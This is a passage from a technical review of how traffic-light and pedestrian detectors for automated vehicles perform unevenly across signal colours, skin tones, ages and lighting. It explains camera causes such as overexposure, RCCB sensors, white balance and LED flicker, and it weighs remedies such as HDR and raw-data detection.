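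On BSTLD, much of that drop came from lights that are off. YOLOv7 scored 0.62 over all four classes but 0.83 over red, yellow and green. A four-class mAP of 0.95 requires an average of at least 0.93 on the three colours, so they lost about 0.10. On LISA, the colours themselves did much worse, with means between 0.52 and 0.71. On both datasets, a developer who looked only at the validation scores would have seen almost no gap between colours, because an average of 0.93 or more leaves little room for one.

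The research team then drove through Karlsruhe with the YOLOv8x detector they had trained on DTLD. They labelled 9,600 images from these drives and set aside 600, from a separate drive in a different season, for testing. The unchanged detector reached an mAP of 0.28. After fine-tuning (further training) on the other 9,000 images, it reached 0.959.

Polley and colleagues found that the detector almost always named the state correctly during the drives, though it reported many lights where there were none. The 0.28 therefore does not show that it failed to tell red from green on new streets. The new images also contain two combined arrows, straight-left and straight-right, for which DTLD offered no usable training examples. Classes that a detector cannot predict score zero and lower the mean. The rise to 0.959 shows how much local images can help, but it cannot be divided into separate gains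 for colour and arrows.

### One lamp from a construction site

Pavlitska and colleagues photographed a mobile traffic light in Karlsruhe from 2 to 10 metres away. This is a cleaner test of red against green, since both colours came from the same device. The lamp looked larger than the lights in the training datasets, and detectors found it reliably only from more than 6 metres away. The table shows the results beside the red scores from *TLD-READY* for detectors of the same six designs, also trained on BSTLD.

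| Detector | Parameters (millions) | Red AP, BSTLD test | Red AP, mobile light | Green AP, mobile light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7 | 36 | 0.84 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| YOLOv7x | 70 | 0.75 | 0.591 | 0.996 |
| YOLOv8m | 25 | 0.79 | 0.876 | 0.995 |
| YOLOv8x | 68 | 0.78 | 0.711 | 0.995 |
| RT-DETR-L | 32 | 0.78 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| RT-DETR-X | 67 | 0.78 | 0.232 | 0.973 |

Green scores never fell below 0.97, while red scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.997. This spread in red was almost impossible to predict from the BSTLD scores. RT-DETR-L and RT-DETR-X had the same red AP, to two decimals, on the BSTLD test images, but their red scores differed by 0.76 on the mobile light.

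In each of the three pairs, the version with more parameters did worse on red. This may be because larger networks can fit the details of a small training set too closely, and BSTLD has only about 5,000 training images. Three pairs are too few to be sure. The test also can't be used to determine what about this red lamp caused trouble, because it included only one lamp and no second red to compare.

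Detectors trained on the Californian BSTLD did better on this German lamp than detectors trained on the other datasets, two of which come from Germany. This is further evidence against explaining the results by location alone.

### Near-perfect colour reading at known junctions

Some recent studies report practically no colour gap. Saucedo-Soto, Hernández-Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Traffic Lights and Status (Red, Yellow and Green) in Images*, compared five generations of YOLO, from YOLOv8 to YOLOv12. They used one network to detect traffic lights regardless of colour and another to classify their colour, because a single network for both tasks performed worse in their first trials. A program crops the detections with a confidence of at least 0.90 and passes them to the second network.

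The colour networks reached an mAP50 of about 99% with all five versions of YOLO. Accuracy was 0.98 for green with every version, and 0.99 or 1.00 for yellow and red. For each detector, the results table repeats the same precision, recall and AP for all three colours, so only accuracy could show a difference between colours.

These figures measure only colour accuracy, because a light that the first network misses never becomes a cut-out. That network had a recall of 0.90 to 0.92, but it treats all traffic lights as one class, so its recall doesn't show whether the 8 to 10% it missed were mostly red, mostly green or evenly mixed. The gap in detection between colours could therefore be several times larger than the one or two points in the accuracy figures.

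The test was also relatively easy. Apart from a small share of LISA images, the pictures come from ten intersections in Mexico City, and the researchers took their 500 additional "real-time" test images at the same places with the same cameras. Detecting lamps that were in the training images, against the same backgrounds, is much easier than detecting new ones. HDTLR, where training and test images both come from Karlsruhe, gave similarly high scores, and so did the validation images for BSTLD and LISA. A small gap between colours in this kind of test does not guarantee a small gap at other junctions.

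### Tests in which green came last

The slight weakness on green seen in Mexico City also appears in other studies. In their overview of earlier work, Saucedo-Soto and colleagues list 2025 results by Yagob and Sasiadek, based on 650 images, of 0.992 for red, 0.995 for yellow and 0.853 for green, and a detector by Khaled and colleagues that scored 1.00 for steady red and steady yellow and 0.98 for green. *Fourier Domain Adaptation for Traffic Light Detection in Adverse Weather* also reports lower recall for green than for red or yellow in several configurations.

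*DualCam* is the most useful counter-example because it gives the number of lights in each class. Jayarathne and colleagues recorded traffic lights with a wide-angle and a narrow-angle camera side by side and trained two sizes of YOLOv5. They report F1, which weights precision and recall equally, at an IoU threshold of only 0.3.

| Class | Training boxes | Test boxes | F1, small model | F1, large model |
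|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 565 | 901 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Yellow | 452 | 246 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Green, round | 1,198 | 1,251 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Green arrows | 596 | 771 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Red and yellow together | 66 | 80 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

Round green lights had more than twice as many training examples as red ones and still scored 0.22 lower with both models. They were also the most common class in the test images, which should have helped their precision. Neither a shortage of training examples nor rarity in the test images can explain their lower score.

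The hue can't be the whole cause either, since green arrows scored higher than round green lights despite having half as many examples. The choice of classes may be the cause. *DualCam* has three kinds of green arrow and no red or yellow arrows. When a lamp covers only a few pixels, an arrow is hard to tell from a disc, and each mix-up counts as an error, which can lower the score for green but not for red. If this happened, green would score well above 0.62 with arrows and discs counted as one class, but Jayarathne and colleagues don't report that score.

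The signal with red and yellow lit together has the fewest examples of the five classes in the table and, as expected, the lowest score. It is also difficult because it differs from plain red by only one extra lamp.

Other studies do not test yellow lights separately. *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* merges yellow with red because there were too few yellow examples to train a separate class, and argues that a car may safely stop at yellow as well. This is sensible for driving, but the red score then includes an unknown number of yellow lights.

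### Railway signals

Railway signals are the most similar to traffic lights, but the published figures cover detection more than colour recognition. In *Vision Based Railway Track Monitoring using Deep Learning* (2017), a Faster R-CNN detector found 93% of the signals along the route in 30 hours of video, with a precision of 99.4%. A colour rule then checked each predicted box for red and green.

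At night, the share of signals found fell to as little as 20%. Even that figure is generous, because a signal counted as found if the program identified it in at least one frame. The study does not give separate recall for red and green, and the program ignored signals whose colour it could not determine, so the results would not show whether one colour failed more often than the other.

### Pedestrians and skin tone

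The best-known study of skin tone in pedestrian detection is *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019). It used BDD100K, a set of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. It divided pedestrians into a lighter group (types 1 to 3) and a darker group (types 4 to 6) on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors developed to predict how easily skin burns in the sun. It included only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, because skin tone is hard to judge in a small picture.

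One study tested eight versions of Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN that others had trained on MS COCO, a general collection of photographs. At an IoU threshold of 0.75, the average AP was 67.1% for people with lighter skin and 55.9% for people with darker skin. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the averages were 92.0% and 91.4%, and two of the eight detectors scored higher on darker skin.

The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less exact boxes around people with darker skin. The gap that Gustafson and colleagues measured in FACET also grew with the overlap threshold, but in that dataset the darkest tones had the lowest recall at every threshold. For a car that has to brake, finding the person matters far more than whether the box overlaps by 60% or 80%, though a looser box could still distort an estimate of distance.

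Wilson and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. At 0.75, it remained when they removed people who were partly hidden (74.6% for lighter skin against 62.1% for darker skin), and it also remained in daylight images. At night it reversed, with 41.7% for lighter skin and 53.2% for darker skin, but the darker-skinned group at night had only 15 people. The gap in the COCO-trained detectors can't be due to the BDD100K training images, where lighter-skinned pedestrians outnumbered darker-skinned ones by about 3.5 to 1, because those detectors never trained on them. A Faster R-CNN that did train on them had a smaller gap (59.8% against 53.5%) than its COCO-trained counterpart (63.1% against 53.6%).

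Differences in labelling could contribute to the gap. In BDD100K, the box around a person often includes an umbrella or suitcase, while MS COCO labels these as separate objects. A COCO-trained detector that draws a tight box around the body can then pass at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but fail at 0.75. This would produce a gap if one group happened to carry more of these items, which is quite possible in a sample of this size.

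Wilson and colleagues stress that their sample of 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin was small. By their cautious formula, the AP for the darker group could be wrong by 0.17 in either direction, which is more than the gap of 0.11. To confirm a true gap of 0.05, they would have needed about 12,000 people with lighter skin and 4,000 with darker skin. They take some confidence from seeing the gap in many detectors and also in the larger training set. However, the agreement between detectors adds little, since all eight were tested on the same 100 people with darker skin.

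A larger test has since weakened the case for a general gap. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) ran eight detectors on street images and reported that they missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. A later version, renamed *Bias Behind the Wheel*, replaced that result with average miss rates of 30.2% for light-skinned and 29.7% for dark-skinned pedestrians, a difference well within chance.

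The skin-tone labels cover 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, the same numbers that Wilson and colleagues labelled in the BDD100K training images. A pedestrian counted as found at an IoU of 0.5, so the revised result agrees with the near-equal scores that Wilson and colleagues obtained at that threshold. The table shows the share of each group that the detectors missed, with age figures from four datasets and skin-tone figures from BDD100K alone.

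| Detector | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 5.2% | 3.8% | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| RetinaNet | 8.3% | 4.4% | 14.4% | 44.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.9% | 3.3% | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.2% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| ALFNet | 42.6% | 44.0% | 36.6% | 53.5% |
| CSP | 61.4% | 64.8% | 37.7% | 50.4% |
| MGAN | 52.9% | 54.9% | 33.6% | 46.5% |
| PRNet | 59.7% | 59.4% | 44.7% | 61.3% |

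The average combines two groups of detectors with different results. The first four detectors, which recognise many kinds of object, all missed lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. The difference was statistically significant for three of the four, and RetinaNet missed almost twice as large a share of lighter-skinned people. The other four specialise in pedestrians and did far worse on BDD100K, but none had a statistically significant gap. The lighter-skinned people in these images were probably in slightly more difficult scenes on average, which is a more likely explanation than light skin being hard to detect.

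Skin-tone labels based on photographs can be unreliable. Cook (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, compared people's ratings with measurements by a calibrated instrument and warns that the camera and the surroundings can greatly change how skin looks in a picture. A person photographed in shade may therefore be labelled as having darker skin because the image is dark. If detectors struggle with dark images, the effect of brightness would then look like a gap by skin tone. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), which introduces 42,313 images of 3,564 people, also found darker tones strongly underrepresented, even in datasets made for testing fairness.

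Some newer studies examine other parts of the problem. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares pedestrians by pose and by how much of them is hidden. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) examines whether a car controlled by a language model gives way to a pedestrian it has detected.

### Size and darkness

In the later version of the study by Li and colleagues, all eight detectors missed children far more often than adults, with average miss rates of 43.9% and 23.8%. The difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that size explains the gap, because children have smaller bounding boxes, as do the pedestrians that the detectors missed. This is plausible and matches the steep fall in scores for small traffic lights. Comparing children with adults whose boxes are equally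 tall would show how much of the gap remains to be explained by posture, clothing or a shortage of children in the training images.

Detectors missed more people in every group at night. The share of adults missed rose from 18.8% to 37.7% and the share of children from 41.3% to 63.2%, widening the gap between them by 3 percentage points. Detectors missed men and women about equally by day (17.2% and 17.3%), but missed more women than men at night (36.6% and 33.2%). Height and clothing colour could both contribute to this difference, but the images have no labels for either. The difference by skin tone grew from 0.2 to 3.2 percentage points, with lighter-skinned people missed more often, but was not significant by day or at night.

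Li and colleagues also sorted the images into three levels of contrast and found no steady trend. But they measured contrast across the whole image, which is a poor guide to how well one person stands out. A night street with bright shop windows has high overall contrast, yet a man in a dark coat against a dark wall can be almost invisible. To test for an effect of tone, researchers would have to measure the contrast between each person and the pixels around them.

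### Clothing, lighting and background

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested clothing directly, prompted by crash statistics. Its article *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that automatic emergency braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads.

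In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin that crossed the road at night. The mannequin wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips placed to show how a body moves. Kidd and Spivey used light towers to set the illumination at the crossing to 0, 10 or 20 lux, where 20 lux is the level that US federal guidance recommends. The mannequin and its movement were the same each time, so size and posture could not cause differences in braking.

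The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of the trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. Most surprisingly, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the mannequin with reflective strips, however bright the street lighting was. According to Streetsblog USA's *alarming report shows that two auto braking systems cant see people* (2025), the Honda also hit the mannequin with the reflective jacket every time.

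The Mazda did slow down for the same mannequin in plain black, by 30% with low beams and 68% with high beams on an unlit road. The strips thus made a visible pedestrian harder for the system to recognise. This may be because a black figure with a few glaring strips looks unlike the pedestrians in the training images, or because the strips overwhelm the camera. Kidd and Spivey leave open whether the hardware or the software is at fault.

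In the tests reported in Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), the Subaru stopped in every trial but one. When the mannequin wore reflective strips at 10 lux, the car slowed by more than 80% but did not stop. Since one system on the market worked with nearly all the same clothes and lighting, the failures of the other two were avoidable.

The tests measured braking, which also depends on other sensors and on how a manufacturer weighs false alarms, so a collision does not prove that the camera missed the mannequin. The strips were on black, whereas real safety clothing is usually bright orange or yellow, so the results may not apply to it. Three cars also cannot represent the whole market.

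The Mazda slowed more for white clothing than for black but, according to Claims Journal, it slowed less for white as the street lighting increased. The background may partly explain this, since the towers that light up a pedestrian also light up the road. *CSNR and JMIM Based Spectral Band Selection for Reducing Metamerism* (Li, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows a related case in daylight, in which a piece of clothing and a patch of asphalt have nearly the same colour in an ordinary camera image but reflect light quite differently at other wavelengths, including the near infrared, which people cannot see. When the researchers built images from three selected narrow bands of light, one of them in the near infrared, a standard measure of visible colour difference between road users and their background rose by 247%. They did not run a detector on the images, so nobody knows how many more pedestrians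 it would find. The example still shows why a ranking of coat colours would be of little use without the background, since a grey coat that disappears against asphalt may stand out clearly against a hedge.

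## How lamps, exposure and sensors change the recorded colour

Some of the gap between signal colours can arise before the image reaches the detector. Light from a lamp passes through a lens and a colour filter and charges the sensor's pixels during the exposure. The camera then processes the resulting signal in several steps. *FreqAdapt* (2026), a study of detection on unprocessed camera data, lists the usual steps as demosaicing (filling in the colours that each pixel's filter blocked), white balance, colour correction, tone mapping, denoising, sharpening and gamma correction, and notes that their errors can accumulate. Engineers designed these steps for human viewers, and the steps may not keep a red lamp distinct from a yellow one.

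### How bright the lamps are

American specifications have long required different intensities for different signal colours. *Increasing Market Penetration of LED Traffic Signals in New York State* (Bullough and Suozzo, 2000) reported that the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE) set higher intensities for green and yellow than for red, while European countries and Japan used the same intensity for all three. It cited a daytime viewing study in which response times and missed signals supported the American approach.

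Data sheets from two manufacturers, Dialight and Leotek (2019), list the same minimum intensities for LED lamps that meet ITE's supplement on circular LED signals. Leotek dates the supplement to June 2005. The table gives the values in candela.

| Lamp diameter | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 inches | 165 | 215 | 410 |
| 12 inches | 365 | 475 | 910 |

Yellow must be about 2.5 times as intense as red, and green 1.3 times, but individual lamps can differ from these ratios. Two yellow lamps of the same size can differ in intensity by more than a factor of two. For example, Leotek sells a low-power 12-inch yellow lamp of 410 candela, which it does not claim meets an ITE standard.

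The current European standard for signal heads is EN 12368:2024, described in DIN's *Traffic control equipment* (2024). It replaced the 2015 edition in April 2024, according to Genorma (2024). The equal European values in Bullough and Suozzo's review predate both editions, so the standard itself is the source for today's limits.

Candela values measure brightness as the human eye sees it, which differs from what a camera records. Dialight gives dominant wavelengths of 625 nanometres for red, 590 for yellow and 500 for green, and the eye is about 2.4 times as sensitive at 590 as at 625 or 500. If each lamp emitted only its dominant wavelength, a yellow lamp at the American minimum would emit about as much power as a red one, and a green lamp about 30% more. With equal candela values, yellow would have only about 40% of the power of red. Yellow lamps elsewhere could therefore be dimmer relative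 to red ones than in the American signals a detector was trained on.

### Overexposure moves red towards yellow

Many cameras automatically set the exposure so that the whole picture averages to a medium grey. This works badly for a small bright object on a dark background. In *Optimize-at-Capture* (2026), which measured heart rates with a camera inside a car, the dark roof and rear seats filled most of the frame, so the camera lengthened the exposure until the subject's face was completely overexposed. A signal lamp at night is a more extreme case because it is much brighter than a face and covers far fewer pixels.

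An overexposed lamp loses its colour as well as its detail. The numbers in the next table are invented for illustration. Each colour channel records a value in proportion to the light it receives, up to a maximum of 1. The red lamp also registers a little green and blue because the camera's colour filters pass overlapping ranges of wavelengths.

| Lamp | Light (red, green, blue) | True hue | Recorded | Hue | Recorded at double exposure | Hue |
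|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.0, 0.6, 0.2 | 6° | 1, 0.6, 0.2 | 30° | 1, 1, 0.4 | 60° |
| Yellow | 4.0, 2.4, 0.1 | 35° | 1, 1, 0.1 | 60° | 1, 1, 0.2 | 60° |
| Green | 0.2, 4.0, 2.4 | 155° | 0.2, 1, 1 | 180° | 0.4, 1, 1 | 180° |

Clipping removes most of the red lamp's red light but none of its green, so the recorded colour moves to orange. At double the exposure, the green channel is full too, and the red lamp has the same pure yellow hue as the yellow lamp. The two recorded colours differ only slightly, in their blue values. The green lamp's hue moves 25 degrees towards cyan, which no other signal colour uses. At five times the original exposure, the red and green lamps both appear white.

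Overexposure therefore makes red and yellow hard to tell apart well before it affects the difference between red and green. *Audio-Visual Traffic Light State Detection for Urban Robots* found green pedestrian lights at hues of 150 to 200 degrees, while an earlier study it cites used 80 to 140 degrees for vehicle lights in Hangzhou. Both ranges are far from red, although they do not overlap. The colour rule in *AnchorReasoning* made errors that mostly involved yellow, which fits the clipping example, but the study did not test whether the misread lights were overexposed.

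Besides hue, a detector can use the position of the lit lamp. In a vertical housing, red is at the top and yellow in the middle, so position can identify the colour if the housing is visible and large enough. At night, glare in the lens often removes this clue. *NightIQA* (2026), a benchmark for judging the quality of night images, includes a street lamp hidden by its halo and starburst. But the halo can also help to identify the colour. Where the halo is a tenth as bright as the lamp, the red lamp in the example gives red, green and blue values of 0.4, 0.06 and 0.02, which are all below the limit and keep the true hue of 6 degrees. For an overexposed lamp, a program should therefore read the hue from the rim and not from the brightest pixels.

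### Sensors that calculate green

Most colour cameras use the Bayer pattern, in which every block of four pixels has one red filter, two green and one blue. Many car cameras replace the two green filters with clear ones, which let more light through and give a better picture in the dark. This is an RCCB (red-clear-clear-blue) sensor. A clear pixel records red, green and blue together, so the camera has to calculate green by subtraction:

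green = clear − red − blue

*Detecting traffic lights with RCCB sensors*, a note from Imatest, which makes image-quality testing software, explains that the equation assumes white-balanced channels and fails if any of them is clipped. In the image that prompted the note, red and yellow lights looked the same because the red channel was saturated. Imatest could not tell whether the saturation occurred at capture or in later processing.

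The note's method scores each signal colour and chooses the colour with the highest score. The red score is red − green − blue, and the yellow score equals twice the smaller of red and green, minus blue. The table gives both scores for the red and yellow lamps from the clipping example, with limits chosen so that only one channel clips at a time.

| Lamp | Red | Clear | Blue | Calculated green | Hue | Red score | Yellow score |
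|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, no clipping | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 6° | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Red, red channel clipped at 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 55° | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Yellow, no clipping | 4.0 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 35° | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Yellow, clear channel clipped at 4.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 9° | 3.2 | 1.3 |

When the red channel clips, subtracting it from the clear channel counts the missing red light as green, so red looks yellow. If the clear channel clips instead, the calculated green value is too low, and yellow looks red. Imatest has not tested its equations in an experiment, but the arithmetic behind these two errors does not depend on Imatest's scores.

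The two errors probably arise at different stages. Clear pixels collect more light than red ones, so if all pixels have the same exposure and capacity, the clear channel clips first and a yellow light looks red. The car then stops when it might have continued. Red can clip alone when the camera multiplies the red channel after capture, for example for white balance. This error is more dangerous because it makes a red light look yellow, but it is easier to prevent, since the sensor recorded the right values and only the software has to change.

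Bosch recorded BSTLD with an RCCB sensor and converted the raw files to 8-bit colour images, which are meant for debugging but may also be used for training. Bosch warns of unusual colours in the converted images but does not specify which colours look wrong, so the sensor is a plausible but unproven cause of trouble with red and yellow in BSTLD. Training the same detector once on the raw files and once on the converted images, then comparing the recall for each colour, would test this directly.

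Research on camera filters suggests that the problem is widespread. In *Optimization of automotive color filter arrays for traffic light color separation*, Weikl, Schroeder and Stechele (2020) found that common automotive filter patterns separated the signal colours poorly. An optimised pattern matched their reference with slightly lower sensitivity. In *Non-RGB color filter options and traffic signal detection capabilities*, Funatsu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that yellow is hard to tell from red with some high-sensitivity patterns, and propose shifting the wavelength at which the red filter starts to let light through. A 4 × 4 pattern presented at the AutoSens conference leaves half the pixels clear and divides the rest among red, green and blue. Its developers report that it works about as well as a Bayer sensor for recognising distant traffic lights.

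Singh, Singh and Singh (2026), in *The GYYCy Color Filter Array*, remove the red filter altogether. They calculate red by subtracting green from yellow, much as the human eye compares signals from two types of cone cell, and report better sensitivity and colour accuracy. Since red again depends on a subtraction, clipping would presumably distort it as well. Weikl and colleagues measured the distance between colours, and Funatsu and colleagues tested how well the colours separate, partly in simulation. We can't tell from either measure how many more red lights a detector would find.

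### White balance and the step to 8 bits

White balance multiplies the colour channels so that white and grey objects look neutral in sunlight, in shade or under street lamps. If a white wall has a red value of 240 out of 255, the camera multiplies all red values by 255/240. This correction is useful for a painted sign, whose colour depends on the light falling on it. But a signal lamp produces its own light, so automatic white balance changes its recorded colour even though the lamp is the same.

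Yellow's recorded hue shifts most because it depends on the balance between two strong channels, whereas red has only one. When the yellow lamp from the example is dim enough that nothing clips, multiplying the red channel by 1.5 lowers the lamp's hue from 35 to 23 degrees, and multiplying it by 0.7 raises the hue to 51. With the same two settings, the red lamp's hue stays between 4 and 9 degrees.

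Gamma correction, which brightens dark values more than bright ones, also affects hue. Suppose the camera scales the red lamp's RGB values down to 1, 0.15 and 0.05 to fit the range. Applying the common exponent of 1/2.2 changes them to 1, 0.42 and 0.26, which moves the hue from 6 to 13 degrees without any clipping. This shift is harmless if it is the same in every image, but becomes a problem when training and test images come from cameras with different processing.

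The last step reduces the 4,096 levels of a 12-bit file to the 256 of an 8-bit image. According to *Dark-ISP* (2025), a study of low-light detection, this loses substantial information. The converter can compress the whole range or cut off the top. Cutting off the top can keep the road bright, but it may clip lamps that the 12-bit file still records correctly.

### Dim, distant and shaded lamps

Too little light causes different errors. Daylight scattered by the lens or reflected from the signal's cover adds roughly equal amounts of red, green and blue. If a dim red lamp has red, green and blue values of 0.10, 0.015 and 0.005, adding 0.10 to each leaves its hue at 6 degrees but lowers its saturation from 0.95 to 0.48. The lamp looks pale, so a detector is more likely to miss it or report it as off than to call it yellow. Sunlight can also make an unlit lamp look lit, an effect called phantom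 light. DIN's *Traffic control equipment* (2015) lists phantom light among the factors that determine a signal's visibility, along with background brightness, distance and viewing angle.

Rounding changes the hue of dim lamps. A red lamp with 12-bit red, green and blue values of 64, 10 and 3 has a hue of 7 degrees. Dividing these values by 16 and rounding them for an 8-bit image gives 4, 1 and 0, which changes the hue to 15 degrees. Gamma correction before rounding reduces this error because it gives dark values more of the 256 levels.

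A distant lamp covers few pixels, which makes its colour harder to measure. A lamp 4 pixels across covers about 12 pixels, and only three of them have a red filter in either a Bayer or an RCCB sensor. The camera estimates the red values of the other nine from their neighbours, some of which show the dark housing. On an RCCB sensor, the calculated green value also contains noise from three channels. If the noise is equal and independent in each, green has √3, or about 1.7, times as much noise as a directly measured channel. This extra noise means that the brightness advantage of RCCB sensors in the dark is smaller for colour.

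### LED flicker

LED signals can look dark in an image even when they are lit, as with the lit BSTLD lamps labelled "off". Most LED lamps control their brightness by switching on and off too quickly for the eye to notice, and a short exposure can fall entirely within a dark phase. The switching is meant to avoid any colour shift. Bullough and Suozzo explain that incandescent lamps change colour when dimmed, while LEDs hardly do.

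If a lamp switches at f cycles per second and is lit for a share d of each cycle, an exposure of t seconds that starts at a random moment misses the light with a probability of

1 − d − t × f

or zero if this is negative. At 90 cycles per second, a lamp that is lit 10% of the time is dark in 45% of images with an exposure of 5 milliseconds. With an exposure of 11 milliseconds, it always appears.

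Averaging over several frames doesn't always help. *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* (Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a camera that takes 30 frames per second. A lamp at exactly 180 cycles per second does not flicker in the video, because every exposure falls in the same part of the cycle. With a short exposure, the lamp could also be dark in every frame. At 180.5 cycles per second, the lamp brightens and fades once every two seconds in the video, so it may vanish for about a second at a time.

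Wittpahl and colleagues simulated 24 combinations of lamp and exposure. The lamp stood out from its background less often at low frequencies and with short pulses, and more often with an 11-millisecond exposure than with a 5-millisecond one. They did not model colour, so we cannot tell from their results whether flicker affects red more than green. It may well have done so in older signals. Among the municipalities in Bullough and Suozzo's review that named the colours, 78% were installing red LEDs but only 11% were installing yellow ones. A signal with an LED for red and an incandescent bulb for yellow would flicker mainly in red.

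### Camera-side remedies and their costs

A shorter exposure reduces clipping, though less for a pulsed lamp than for a steady one, and it makes flicker worse. Cutting the exposure from 11 to 2.75 milliseconds reduces the light recorded from a steady lamp to a quarter. If a lamp pulses 90 times per second and is lit half the time, the shorter exposure still records half the light when it falls within a pulse, and records none in a quarter of the images. TIER IV, which makes cameras for automated vehicles, recommends an exposure of at least 11 milliseconds, but acknowledges that this overexposed the image on earlier sensors. Its own cameras use pixels that hold more charge before they saturate. Even at this exposure, a lamp's recorded brightness can vary between frames, because some exposures contain more pulses than others.

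Setting the exposure for the lamp instead of the whole picture avoids some of this conflict. The method in *Optimize-at-Capture* kept exposures below 5 milliseconds in one case and prevented any clipping in the part of the face used to measure heart rate. At a rainy dusk, however, it could not expose for long enough, and the camera's ordinary automatic exposure gave more accurate heart rates. A car could set its exposure for signals in a similar way by using a map of the lights, like the one in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (Fairfield and Urmson, 2011), to choose which pixels determine the exposure.

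Other systems take two exposures. The camera in *Robust and Accurate Object Velocity Detection by Stereo Camera for Autonomous Driving* (2020) captures a long exposure for objects and lanes and a short one for lights and signs within the same frame. Its designers keep the two images separate because fitting the full range of night-time brightness into one picture would lose too much information, so the system has a second image to process.

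A*STAR's *Helping driverless cars see red (and green and amber)* (2019) reports an average accuracy of more than 96% for a two-exposure system, although its developers had not yet tested it at night, when clipping is worst. *Traffic Light and Vehicle Signal Recognition with High Dynamic Range Imaging* explains that the system searches for possible lights in the dark image, where few other objects are visible, and classifies them in the bright one. The clipping example suggests that the dark image would often be better for reading the colour too.

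High-dynamic-range (HDR) capture merges several exposures into one picture. *SoK* (2024), a survey of camera security in automated vehicles, notes that HDR sensors are common in cars but can produce artefacts on fast-moving objects, because the exposures are taken one after another. When a lamp is only a few pixels wide, even a small shift between exposures can blend the lamp with its housing in the merged picture.

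In *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025) measured the effect of clipping in a simulation. They brightened 100 street images by factors of 1.5 to 4, clipped them, and ran several sizes of the YOLOv10 detector on them without retraining. They also simulated a modulo sensor, whose pixels restart from zero when full, and used software to reconstruct the original brightness. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

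| YOLOv10 version | Clipped, 1.5 times brighter | Clipped, 4 times brighter | Modulo sensor, 4 times brighter | Ideal HDR image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (small) | 36.5 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 42.1 |
| b (medium) | 43.5 | 41.8 | 48.1 | 51.2 |
| x (largest) | 44.9 | 27.1 | 48.1 | 62.3 |

Clipping lowered the scores of the small and largest versions much more than those of the medium one, so its effect depends heavily on the detector. With the largest version, capturing three exposures and running detection took 136 milliseconds, compared with 66 for a single exposure. A car at 50 km/h travels about one metre in the extra 70 milliseconds, which is a modest delay for a large gain. But the ideal HDR scores assume a perfect merge with no motion artefacts, and the objects were mostly vehicles and pedestrians, not signals.

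The modulo sensor needs only 79 milliseconds, but it may work poorly for signals. The reconstruction assumes that neighbouring pixels differ by less than half of the sensor's range, but at the edge of a bright lamp in a black housing, the difference can be several times the full range.

Detectors can also work directly on raw sensor data, which avoids clipping and rounding in later processing but cannot restore light already lost in the sensor. *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the first layer of existing detectors with one that handles bright and dark regions differently and treats the green channel separately from red and blue. On AODRaw, 7,785 raw images taken in varied light and weather, this method raised mAP compared with using ordinary images, from 18.4% to 23.3% for Cascade R-CNN and from 16.6% to 22.3% for Deformable DETR. Speed fell only from 40.8 to 38.1 frames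 per second for Cascade R-CNN and from 43.1 to 42.3 for Deformable DETR.

Raw data alone was not always enough. Without the new layer, Cascade R-CNN scored slightly lower on raw data (18.1%) than on ordinary images, while Deformable DETR scored higher on raw data (20.5%). On another dataset with artificially altered exposure, a detector trained on plain raw data scored 87.7% on both normal and overexposed images but 80.3% on dark ones. Wang and colleagues' method raised the score for dark images to 84.7%. In one scene, the detector using ordinary images missed most small objects, including traffic lights, while most of the raw-data methods found the majority of them. Wang and colleagues do not give separate scores for red, yellow and green lights.

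The main drawback of raw data is its dependence on the camera. According to *RAWild* (2026), raw-data detectors are tuned to one sensor and fail easily when the sensor changes, because sensors differ in colour sensitivity, bit depth and exposure. A manufacturer that changes its camera may have to collect new training images. However, raw files let developers simulate other exposures for training, using values that processing has not yet clipped.

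Fixed white balance is the cheapest remedy because it needs no new hardware. The camera uses the same multipliers in all conditions, so a lamp that does not clip keeps the same hue by day and by night. However, the rest of the scene takes on a colour cast under street lamps or at dusk, and strong casts can make neural networks less accurate at recognising other objects. A system with a separate image for signals can use fixed white balance for that image and automatic white balance for everything else.

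## How unequal training data and a shift in brightness produce the gap

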